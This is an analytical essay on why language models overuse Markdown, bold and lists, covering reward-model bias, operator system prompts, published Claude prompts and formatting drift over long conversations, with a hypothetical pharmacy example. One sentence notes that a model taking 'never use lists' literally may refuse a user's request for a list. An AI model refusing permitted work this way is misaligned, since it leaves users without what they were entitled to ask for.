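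The researchers then used the biased reward models to train policies. Offline DPO, which used a fixed batch of the model's own replies, made bold and lists more common. Online training, in which the reward model keeps scoring new replies as the policy changes, increased formatting more. One round of it on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000. Their explanation is that a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

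To fix this, they used a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for the effect of formatting, and kept only the quality score. This cut the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change on a standard test of reward models. The result corresponds to the middle row of the first table, where the formatting bonus is zero. A zero bonus keeps training from making the pharmacy's problem worse, but it leaves the 10% of replies that are badly formatted and doesn't give chat users the lists they seem to like. To satisfy both the pharmacy and chat users, the reward has to depend on the context.

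### Do reward models use a stated preference?

A model can predict quite well which reply people prefer in ordinary label data without reading the prompt. Movva and colleagues trained simple predictors on numerical summaries of the replies and found that including the prompt did not improve the predictions. They suspect that a reply usually reveals the request, as when it begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. A full reward model can extract more information from the prompt than their predictors could, but training on such data probably provides only weak pressure to connect a formatting preference with anything in the context.

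*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested the connection directly. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. A model then rewrote the request four times, so that each reply was the best fit for one version. In a task about defining armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal reply. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one.

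A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the differences between the requests would rank the same reply first under all four and be right 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models ranked the right reply first 49.27% of the time, about a third of the way from 25% to a perfect score. In comparisons of two replies, where ignoring the request gives 50%, the best result was 69.97%. So current reward models do use stated preferences, but other features of the replies often outweigh them.

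Model size made little difference. The 49.27% came from Qwen3-235B, a large general model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four replies, while a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters scored 49.16%. Qwen's rankings were also more sensitive to phrasing. It gave the same order for three wordings of the same request in only 16% of cases, against 58% for the Skywork model. This matters for the long tail because operators will ask for plain text in many different ways.

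The benchmark differs considerably from the pharmacy's case. It puts the preference in the user's message and has no dimension for Markdown. Zhou and Li even discarded source prompts with phrases like "you are", which open many system prompts. Language models wrote both the requests and the replies, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so some errors may be reasonable disagreements. A system prompt might also be harder to apply than an instruction beside the question, or easier if the starting model was trained extensively with system prompts.

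Training can teach a reward model to use context better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced data in which changing the context reverses which response to the same prompt is preferred. In the worked example, these labels determine v. Existing models benefited from the added context but did not always make full use of it, and fine-tuning a reward model on such data greatly improved its context-specific predictions.

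The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese open model, describes a related approach taken for a different reason. The model's developers wanted one reward model instead of several, but their preference data from different fields conflicted. They put a different system prompt in front of each kind of data, and the reward model learned to score accordingly. A reward model can therefore learn to change how it scores based on the system prompt. But this was the easier part of the problem, because the developers wrote those prompts themselves and had labels for each.

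### DPO and separate reward models under shift

Lin and colleagues tested whether the reward implicit in a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar data as well as a separate reward model does. They trained both types of model on HH-RLHF, Arena votes or UltraFeedback, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on held-out labels from the same dataset and on labels from other datasets.

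On familiar data, the separate reward model and the DPO reward performed about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. The DPO reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the replies changed.

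None of these shifts consisted of adding a system prompt. RMGAP comes a little closer to testing that. On it, the Tulu 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters chose the right reply in 62.68% of pairs, against 55.38% for the corresponding DPO model. The DPO model thus did only about five points better than if it had ignored the stated preference. These tests measure how well the DPO model ranks replies that other models wrote, which may not match how it formats its own.

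A developer with a separate reward model can also train the policy on unlabelled operator prompts, which helps if the reward model scores replies correctly under those prompts. If the reward model has only the single +0.77 bonus for lists, the extra training pushes the policy towards lists in contexts where operators forbade them. DPO on bare questions avoids that mistake because it never trains in those contexts, but it also can't correct any habit that carries over to them.

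### Other causes of the same habit

Lambert writes that worked examples teach formatting, among other things, so they could produce unwanted lists even without preference labels. Most of Tulu 3's worked examples are single-turn, so the mismatch with real products could start with them. Lambert also writes that preference training generalises far better across domains than training on worked examples. If so, a habit learned from preference labels should spread further beyond the bare questions used in training than one learned from worked examples.

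In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model already used a lot of bold text and lists before they trained it further. A version that other researchers had tuned only on worked examples used much less. Meta's model had also been through preference training, so preference labels may explain the difference. The evidence is weak, though, because the two models learned from different worked examples.

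In the same experiments, training the policy made lists more common even with the reward model that gave them almost no weight. Perhaps that reward model gave higher scores to long or thorough replies, which tend to contain lists. If so, a developer could get the weight on formatting exactly right and still end up with too many lists.

Annotators' taste is a simpler explanation for much of the formatting in ordinary chat. If most people prefer lists, a model that writes many of them has correctly learned that preference, and collecting labels with system prompts would change nothing where the operator has no view on format. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, and no other feature in that dataset divided people as much. Some of the preference for lists may also come from careless voting. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the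 French government's model-comparison site, where voters may not read both replies before choosing. The site's developers warn that length, tone or formatting may sway them.

The interface in which people read replies can also affect how they judge formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes collected in a chat application that renders Markdown as rich text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their replies in Markdown, and they ranked lower than they otherwise would have. When Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

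Scale AI asked people to compare replies during conversations they were already having, and the votes still favoured formatting. Earlier turns alone evidently don't remove this preference. If a developer replaced single-turn labels with multi-turn ones collected in the same kind of chat window, still without operator instructions, the model might use lists about as much as before.

### Generalisation from instructions, and a missing experiment

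The harm may still be small if capable models follow an instruction like "plain text only" whether or not any preference label covered it. RMGAP partly supports this, since even reward models with no special training for the task did much better than chance. The harm also depends on how often the policy formats replies in the plain-text context before training. If it starts at 0.1% rather than 10%, the mistaken bonus of +0.77 raises the rate to less than 0.5% at β = 0.5, but to 69% at β = 0.1. A well-behaved starting model therefore protects well against the bonus only when training is light, meaning β is high.

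The sceptic's case is also stronger for some instructions than for others. "Do not use Markdown" appears in countless documents and prompts, so a reward model has probably learned its meaning before training on any preference labels. If a system prompt only mentions text messages, the model must first infer something about phones, and that inference must then override a preference learned from thousands of labels. RMGAP suggests that reward models are unreliable at the second step even when the request is explicit.

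To measure how much the missing context matters, a researcher could have annotators judge the same reply pairs twice, once with bare questions and once with a variety of operator prompts. The researcher would use each set of labels to train a separate reward model and policy, keeping the starting model, worked examples and annotation window the same. They would then count how many of each policy's replies are formatted in ordinary chat and in contexts that call for plain text.

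No one seems to have published this experiment, though a paper on another topic may contain a relevant comparison. The preference-reversal data from 2024 comes closest, but it improved preference prediction, which is different from improving a policy's formatting. If missing context is the main cause, the two policies should format ordinary chat similarly and differ sharply where the operator wants plain text. If the worked examples are the main cause, the difference should be small in both cases.

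## Operator system prompts and formatting defaults

Operators can correct many of a model's formatting habits by stating in the system prompt what format they want. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guides on wording such instructions, and Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat application. These documents contain almost no measurements, but they are a useful record of the habits that operators ran into, because developers usually write workarounds only for problems that have occurred.

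### What operators ask for

The pharmacy's instruction combines two common requests, plain text and a fixed length. Other operators want text that software will read aloud, replies that follow a house template, or output that another program can process.

| Request | Typical failure | Safeguard outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Asterisks, pound signs or mathematical markup on the screen | A filter that removes the marks |
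| Speech | Symbols and long lists that make no sense aloud | A filter, for the symbols only |
| Fixed length | A message that runs over the limit | A character count, then a second attempt |
| House template | Missing or reordered parts | A check for the required parts |
| Machine-readable output | Text that the receiving program cannot parse | A schema that restricts what the model can write |

Filters are better at removing formatting symbols than at rewriting text. If software deletes the asterisks from a list, the items are still fragments, and if it deletes the bars from a table, the numbers are hard to tell apart. For a reply to read well as a text message, the model has to write it as one from the start.

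Markdown is also not the only markup involved. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, in the version of November 2026, the latest Claude models write mathematics in LaTeX by default. LaTeX needs special software to display it, so a dose of half a tablet could reach a customer's phone as "\frac{1}{2}". Anthropic supplies a sample instruction for operators who want ordinary characters, with a slash for division and an asterisk for multiplication. (A filter that deletes asterisks would then delete the multiplication signs.)

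Operators can influence length in several ways, none of them exact. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, describes a verbosity setting that makes the final answer longer or shorter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends the low setting for concise replies and suggests adding a word budget to the prompt, such as "under 400 words". An operator can also cap the number of tokens, but a model that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence.

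Anthropic and OpenAI give different advice on machine-readable output. Developers used to start the model's reply themselves, for example with an opening brace, so that the model would continue in the same format. Anthropic dropped support for this technique with its Claude 4.6 models. It now offers structured outputs, a feature that constrains the reply to a schema, but suggests first asking for the structure in the prompt, because newer models can match complex schemas reliably. OpenAI advises operators to take the schema out of the prompt where possible and use its own version of the feature.

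A schema can leave open how the text inside a field is formatted. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-5.5 requires a final answer with the parts "completed_actions", "customer_message" and "blockers". If an operator turned this into a schema, software could guarantee that the customer message exists and contains text, but the text could still be a bulleted list.

### Broken rules and missed hints

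If the pharmacy's system prompt rules out Markdown and the model uses it anyway, the model has broken a stated rule. If the prompt only mentions that replies go out by text message, a model that sends a formatted guide has failed to infer that it should avoid Markdown. An operator might see the same asterisks in both cases, but the two problems need different tests.

A program can easily count broken rules by searching each reply for asterisks and checking its length. But the rate per reply can understate how often customers encounter violations. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its replies, independently each time, about 6% of six-turn conversations contain at least one bad reply. At 5% per reply, the figure is 26%. In practice, the violations probably cluster on questions that invite a list of steps, such as how to refill a prescription.

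To score missed hints, someone has to decide what each hint implied, perhaps by looking at the reply on an actual phone. Hints may be hard for models to follow, since the reward models in Zhou and Li's benchmark often ranked the wrong reply first even when the user had stated a preference explicitly.

Both tests also need cases in which the operator or user wants a list. Otherwise a model that never formats anything would get a perfect score, and operators would only discover later that it leaves out tables they need.

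Hints matter because the model can't see the screen. According to OpenAI, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, told GPT-5 in the system prompt that users would see its code edits as proposals they could reject, and the model then carried out longer tasks with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.1 tells operators to let the model know if their product hides tool output, because otherwise it may run a command to "show" the user something that never appears on the screen. Both examples concern programming agents, but the pharmacy's model lacks the same kind of information about the phone.

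### OpenAI's defaults for the API

If the operator gives no hint about formatting, the model developer's default applies. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 states that the model does not use Markdown in its final answers through the API by default, because developers' applications may not render it. In the 2024 Model Spec, by contrast, the default style was interactive and used Markdown.

A simple calculation shows when such a default makes sense. Let q be the share of requests whose replies appear in software that renders Markdown. Let g be the average benefit of formatting there, and c the average cost of stray symbols elsewhere. Formatting is the better default only if

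q · g > (1 − q) · c, or q > c / (c + g).

If stray symbols do three times as much harm as formatting does good, Markdown is the better default only when more than 75% of requests come from software that renders it. OpenAI may have better estimates of these numbers than outsiders do, but it has not said that it made this comparison. The calculation also assumes that operators keep the default, though they can change it with a sentence or two.

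OpenAI's sample instruction for operators who want Markdown limits it to places where it is "semantically correct", such as code, lists and tables. OpenAI describes prompts like this as largely successful, without giving a success rate, and says their effect can fade in long conversations.

Some developers disliked the default. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster called it "kind of awkward" to repeat a formatting instruction every few messages, as OpenAI had suggested. Another wanted "dependable rich Markdown formatting". The thread shows that changing a default can move the problem from one group of operators to another, but it doesn't show how many were unhappy, because people who are satisfied with plain text rarely post about it.

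For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's guide includes a sample instruction in the opposite direction. It makes plain paragraphs the default for conversation, explanations, reports and documentation. It tells the model to use headings, bold and lists only when the user asks for them, when the answer needs a clear comparison or ranking, or when prose would be harder to scan. This suggests, but only weakly, that some operators were getting more structure than they wanted. The guide also includes sample personalities for assistants, and those don't imply that there is a problem with GPT-5.5's default personality.

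The pharmacy couldn't rely on that instruction alone. The instruction's exception for text that is hard to scan makes sense for a reader with a large screen, but it doesn't cover software that can't display a list. A model could follow the instruction and still send the customer four numbered steps with bold labels.

OpenAI's guides also include a general warning that contradictory instructions can do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models, because it spends reasoning effort trying to reconcile them. The example is a clinic's scheduling prompt that forbids booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, then later tells the assistant to assign a slot without contacting the patient. A formatting equivalent would be a prompt that first requires plain text and later asks for a table of opening hours.

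For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends keeping words like "never" and "always" for requirements without exceptions. Plain text is such a requirement for the pharmacy, since no customer's phone will render a heading. An operator who only wants fewer lists in a chat application would do better to say when lists are useful, because a model that follows "never use lists" literally may refuse a user who asks for one.

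### Wording a formatting rule

Anthropic recommends that operators describe the format they want, not just the format to avoid. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs."

Anthropic doesn't explain why the positive description works better than a ban, but a model could obey a ban and still write headings in capital letters, number its lines with plain digits, or put a short fragment on every line. The positive description excludes all of these because none of them would read like prose.

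Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. In its example, an operator who wants no ellipses explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic claims that Claude can generalise from such explanations. If so, the model might also avoid arrows, abbreviations and tables, which the operator never mentioned. Giving the reason takes little effort and supplies some of the context that the labels lacked. The pharmacy could write, "Your replies go out as text messages, and phones show asterisks and pound signs exactly as typed."

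Another suggestion is to remove Markdown from the system prompt, because its style might influence the style of the reply. A language model continues the text it is given, and text full of headings and bullets usually continues with more of them. Many operators format their prompts this way, and some of OpenAI's samples open with a Markdown heading. The layout of a system prompt can therefore make bullet points more likely even when the prompt forbids them.

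Anthropic only loosely follows its own advice to word instructions positively. Its longest sample instruction against over-formatting describes "clear, flowing prose", but it also includes a capitalised "DO NOT" and "NEVER", and its label, "avoid_excessive_markdown_and_bullet_points", is a prohibition. Perhaps positive wording alone isn't enough to stop persistent over-formatting. Anthropic publishes no comparison of positive wording with prohibitions. Where a technique names a particular model, Anthropic tells readers to retest it before using it on another.

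An operator can run such a test without access to the model's training. Suppose the pharmacy sends 200 real questions under each of two wordings and counts the replies with stray marks. If the rates are 10% and 2%, the difference is more than three standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. If they are 10% and 8%, the difference is less than one standard error, and the pharmacy would need several thousand questions to detect a difference between the wordings.

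### When the model's habit changes

A formatting rule that works for one model may do harm with its successor. In its guide to Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat, and that many operators' prompts still contain rules against this. Fable 5.1 uses less bold than they did and is less likely to add headings or lists, so Anthropic recommends that operators remove the old rules or replace them with rules for when formatting is appropriate. In its general guide, Anthropic warns that using its long sample instruction with Fable 5.1 can suppress structure that the content needs.

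In a hypothetical example, an operator's anti-formatting rule lowers the log-odds of a list by 3, and a customer asks for instructions that are best given as a list. An older model that would use a list 90% of the time without the rule still uses one 31% of the time with it. Under the same prompt, a newer model's rate falls from 40% to 3%.

Cursor had a similar problem with a prompt that urged older models to be thorough when gathering information. GPT-5 was already thorough, and with this prompt it repeated searches on small tasks, so Cursor softened the wording. OpenAI now advises operators moving to GPT-5.5 to start from the smallest prompt that works rather than carry over every old instruction.

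A formatting rule can also remove a list's bullets without changing its structure. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complains that the Claude models Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs. He attributes this partly to the chat application's system prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

His explanation is plausible and fits the weakness of bans described above. But he doesn't compare the chat application with the API, where Anthropic's chat prompt does not apply. If the same clipped prose appears in API replies to questions sent without a system prompt, the chat prompt can't be the main cause. Anthropic has also noticed dense prose in Fable 5.1, whose chat prompt is more relaxed about lists, but it describes a different fault there, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks.

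### The published Claude prompts

Anthropic has published its chat prompts, and their rules on lists have changed along with the models. The table compares the prompts for four models. The Opus 4.7 text comes from Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the Fable 5 text from Breunig's comparison, and the other two from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026).

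| Situation | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Haiku 4.5 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and explanations | No lists unless the user asks | No lists unless the user asks | No separate rule | No lists unless the user asks |
| Answers with many parts | Lists if essential | Lists if essential | Lists if they help | Lists if essential |
| Ordinary or personal conversation | Prose unless the user asks | Prose unless the user asks | No formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats | Prose unless the user asks |
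| Length of a bullet | At least one or two sentences | At least one or two sentences | No rule | At least one or two sentences |
| Refusals | No bullets | No bullets | No bullets | No bullets |

The older rules conflict in places. For example, they ban lists in explanations but allow them where they are essential, so both rules apply to an explanation with many parts. The Fable 5.1 prompt avoids this conflict by dropping the ban. It also explains that personal chats should be in plain text because formatting can make a friendly conversation feel too formal. Anthropic had already given a reason for the rule on refusals, where it thinks the extra care of full sentences makes the refusal easier to take.

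The Haiku 4.5 prompt is the most informative of the four. Anthropic revised it in November 2026, two months after relaxing the rules for Fable 5.1, but kept the strict formatting rules. Both models serve the same chat application, so if Anthropic had relaxed the rules because it wanted more lists there, it would have had reason to relax them for Haiku too. The difference makes more sense if the strict rules compensate for a tendency that Haiku 4.5 has and Fable 5.1 has largely lost. Anthropic may also have just left an old paragraph unchanged while editing others.

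*Evolution of Claude system prompts*, an independent analysis, draws a stronger conclusion from the survival of the rules on lists and bullets. Anthropic kept these rules while removing its detailed Markdown specifications over time, which the analysis takes as a sign that they proved consistently useful. The Fable 5.1 prompt is evidence against that reading, since Anthropic cut most of the same rules once the model changed. They may have been useful only while the models overused lists.

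Claude receives more instructions than the published text contains. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its products for programming and office work. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a procedure missing from the published prompt, the model described further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on, including some for creating files. A model's account of its own prompt is not strong evidence, but the procedure must have come from outside the published prompt. The additional blocks could also contain formatting rules.

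Operators don't receive the published rules, because Anthropic's chat prompts don't apply to the API. A developer who likes the prose in the Claude application and builds on the same model may get more or fewer lists than expected, depending on the model. The sample instructions in Anthropic's guides partly substitute for the missing rules. Anthropic's replacement rule for Fable 5.1 closely resembles the one in its chat prompt. Like OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.5, it doesn't cover what the display can show.

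### Where the defaults come from

A workaround shows that a habit existed but is little evidence of how the model acquired it. The Claude application is a difficult case for the idea that missing operator context causes over-formatting. It displays Markdown, and its users type ordinary questions into a chat window, much as annotators do. Yet Anthropic wrote several paragraphs to limit lists there. The model apparently formatted too much for its developer's taste even in a setting close to the usual one for collecting labels.

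Other causes are possible. Annotators who compare two replies may favour the one that looks more organised, without wanting every answer in a long conversation to look that way. Training may also have amplified a mild preference, as it did in the calculations with a small β. Or Anthropic's product designers may like lists less than annotators do. Labels with operator prompts would do little for the chat application in any of these cases, although they could still help the pharmacy.

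Through the API, GPT-5 answers bare questions in plain text by default. This raises a different difficulty, because a model should use lists most readily on bare questions if labels on such questions were the main influence on format. OpenAI must therefore have used labels that favoured plain text in that setting, or counteracted the preference for lists in some other way, such as worked examples or a penalty in the reward.

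The formatting default might not have needed training. OpenAI tells operators that they can leave the current date out of their prompts because GPT-5.5 already has it. Training cannot supply today's date, so OpenAI presumably inserts it into the context with each request. OpenAI could also insert a line about Markdown without the operator seeing it, in a separate system message like the one in the gpt-oss format. Whether GPT-5 receives such a line is unknown, but a question sent through the API without a system prompt may still reach the model with text that OpenAI has added.

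The change in Fable 5.1 is just as ambiguous. If Anthropic had lowered the reward for lists everywhere, the model would use fewer of them in text messages and also in technical explanations that need them. If it had instead collected labels under a variety of operator prompts, lists should have become rarer mainly where they don't fit. Anthropic's warning about suppressed structure fits a general reduction slightly better, but it concerns replies written under an explicit rule against formatting, so it is weak evidence of how the model formats without such a rule.

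## Formatting and quality over long conversations

A system prompt may keep the pharmacy assistant's first reply in plain text but not its tenth. By then the instruction is far back in the context, and most of the text after it is the model's own replies. If one of those replies contained a list, the next may copy its format. Training on labels for isolated replies may also have led the model to fit everything into each message, including points it has already covered and answers to questions the customer hasn't finished asking.

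Most of the evidence on these effects comes from task scores and answer lengths, so its bearing on lists and headings is indirect.

### Instructions at the top of a growing context

When GPT-5 stops following a Markdown instruction over a long conversation, OpenAI recommends repeating the instruction every three to five user messages. OpenAI reports that the model then follows it consistently, but doesn't give the failure rate or the number of turns after which the problem appears.

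Dilution is a possible explanation. A language model computes each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones, and the weights add up to one, so each added turn can reduce the weight on the system prompt. At the average message lengths in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 100-token system prompt makes up 59% of the input at the first turn and under 4% at the tenth. By the twentieth message it is about 5,400 tokens back, but repeating it every four messages would keep a copy within about 850 tokens. A short instruction can still get a lot of weight if the model has been trained to attend to it, so these numbers don't predict how often a model will break the rule.

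Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, noticed a similar failure with a length limit. They asked models to summarise about twenty documents in at most 300 words. The models largely kept to the limit when all the documents came in one message, but often exceeded it when they received two documents per turn and had to update the summary each time. The researchers mention this only to explain why they shortened the summaries before scoring them, and they don't report how often it happened.

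The 300-word limit may still influence the model in those conversations. A model that revises its last summary to cover two more documents can exceed the limit just by keeping too much of the old text.

In the same task, a document's position affected how often it was cited. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third. Documents from the first turn were also cited more often than those in the middle. The experiment didn't test instructions, but if they behave like documents, a model should follow a system prompt at the very top more reliably than a customer's request in her third message to stop using lists. Repeating a rule at the end of the conversation should also make it more effective.

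### Earlier replies as examples

Developers often put sample answers in a prompt to make the model copy their style. The model's own earlier replies, which are also in the context, could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

A small effect of this kind can build up. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant formats 10% of its replies when no earlier reply is formatted, and each formatted reply in the history raises the log-odds by 1. If its first reply is plain, the chance that its sixth is formatted is about 18%. If its first reply contains a list, the chance is about 50%. (The effect of 1 is invented for the example.)

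Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for faults that carry over from earlier replies. They had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 real conversations from WildChat, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged such a fault in 104 of 729 replies, or 14.3%. Only 6 were in the category for style and verbose reasoning. The largest category, with 39, may include a few more style faults, since it covers replies that keep the content or style of an earlier one after the user has asked for something else.

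These counts probably understate how often format carries over. The judge was looking for problems, and a judge with no operator formatting rule to check against will rarely see a list that follows another list as a problem.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories. The judge flagged none of the new ones. This suggests that a long context alone wasn't the cause, though the result isn't very surprising, because a fault can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there.

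When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the median length of new replies fell by about 25% across four models. GPT-5, acting as judge, often rated their quality as high as before or higher. The researchers attribute the shorter replies to models' tendency to rehash earlier replies when they see them in full. The summaries may also have served as examples of brevity. Either way, the form of earlier replies affected the length of later ones. However, the histories came from logs of people's chats with language models, so the models were mostly reacting to another model's replies.

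In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every one of a model's own earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software and fell by 0.133 on programming, presumably because the earlier code was useful.

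In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers also repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. This raised scores by 0.068, against 0.069 for the single word. If the sheer length of the history were the main problem, the long filler should have helped less. (A model may find it easy to ignore one word repeated a hundred times, though.)

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The effect barely depended on how far the reply was from the final request. If the same holds for formatting, a list in the first reply could affect the final reply's formatting as much as a list in the reply just before it. Researchers could test this with the same method by removing the Markdown from earlier replies, replaying the conversation and counting the Markdown marks in the final reply.

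Operators can take a precaution without waiting for that test. If the pharmacy's software already strips asterisks before texting a reply to the customer, it can also use the stripped version in the conversation history.

### Complete replies and early answers

Annotators who judge an isolated reply see no later turns, so a clarifying question leaves the request unanswered, and a short reply that saves some details for later looks incomplete beside a thorough one. A reward model trained on their labels may therefore score replies higher when they answer at once, cover every case and end with a summary. In a conversation, those habits would produce premature answers, recaps of what the user has just read, and new headings at every turn. This explanation is a hypothesis, although researchers have measured some of the behaviour it predicts.

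Answering early can be reasonable, because the user can correct a wrong guess. Suppose the model guesses a user's meaning correctly 40% of the time and would be right 90% of the time after asking. Suppose also that a right answer is worth 1 and an extra turn subtracts 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Answering at once is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × (r − 0.1), where r is the chance of getting it right on the second attempt. Asking is better only if r is below about 77%.

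Laban and colleagues found that models recover badly after a wrong turn in a conversation. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The 15 models tested scored on average 39% lower this way than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers joined the pieces into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

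In the programming and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 if the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth. Late attempts also draw on more information, so haste may not explain the whole difference.

Answers also got longer over the course of a conversation. On three of the four tasks measured for length, a model's first attempt was about as long as its answer to the complete instruction, but each later attempt was longer. Final attempts tended to be 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in conversations, compared with 668 in a single turn. The researchers measured length by turn directly, but only for the answer itself, such as the program or database query. They removed the surrounding explanation first, so the figures don't include recaps.

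Longer replies were also associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks, even when comparing runs of the same model on the same instruction. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as things the user said.

Single-turn labels probably don't explain all of this. The dialogues in Meta's preference data for Llama 3 averaged 3.8 turns, yet Llama 3.1 8B kept only 62.5% of its single-turn score, close to the 61% average across all the models. Perhaps few of those dialogues had users who revealed a task bit by bit. The kind of conversation clearly matters, because two models showed no real loss on a translation task in which each turn just added more sentences. Scores seem to drop when a later message changes what the earlier answer should have been.

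Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are unreliable. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that their method greatly reduces it. A well-timed clarifying question should help whichever explanation is right, but labels on isolated replies do little to reward asking one.

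On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that newer models' scores still drop, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. They too scored task success, not formatting.

Repeating instructions helps only a little. When the simulated user restated everything at each turn, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. OpenAI's advice to repeat a Markdown rule may work better than this result suggests, because the model can apply such a rule to each new reply without first abandoning an earlier wrong answer.

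### Repeating the first answer

Research on mathematics gives stronger evidence that single-turn training itself changes behaviour over several turns. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to single questions. They then told it to try again after each wrong answer. For about 70% of the questions it still got wrong after five turns, it had given exactly the same answer all five times.

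Models that other groups had trained with single-turn rewards showed the same tendency. After training, the share of distinct answers across turns fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. Because each model is compared with itself before training, these results are stronger evidence that the training caused the change than a comparison between different models would be.

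The researchers' explanation is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts match with probability

Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Training lowers H, which raises the minimum chance of a repeat. If a model ignored the feedback completely and gave its favourite wrong answer 93% of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row in about 70% of conversations.

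Preference training with a small β concentrates probability in much the same way. If training has made a list almost certain for some type of question, a customer who complains that the last message was hard to read might get another list. But the study used rewards for correct maths answers, not preference labels, and a complaint about readability gives the model much more information than "try again" does.

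Liu and colleagues reduced the repetition using their existing set of single-turn questions. During training, they inserted "try again" after each wrong answer and let the model continue, giving a smaller reward for a late success and penalizing repeated answers. This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14%, while single-turn performance held steady.

### The same request alone and in conversation

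In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) also added turns to single-turn data, but for general chat and with preference pairs. They first built a benchmark to measure how much worse a model does in conversation.

The benchmark takes its requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn chat test. The researchers generated earlier user messages on related topics to make conversations of up to eight user turns, and used an older version of GPT-4 to write the assistant's replies to those messages. The AlpacaEval request comes last and makes sense without the earlier messages. In one conversation, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks for a commentator's description of the winning play in a championship.

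The model under test answers the last request twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. If the earlier turns make no difference, each version should win about half the time.

A second measure is a model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's reply to the single request. The last column of the table shows how many points this win rate changes when the model's own reply comes from the conversation.

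| Model | Conversation reply beats the model's own single-turn reply | Change in win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% | −1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | −7.7 |

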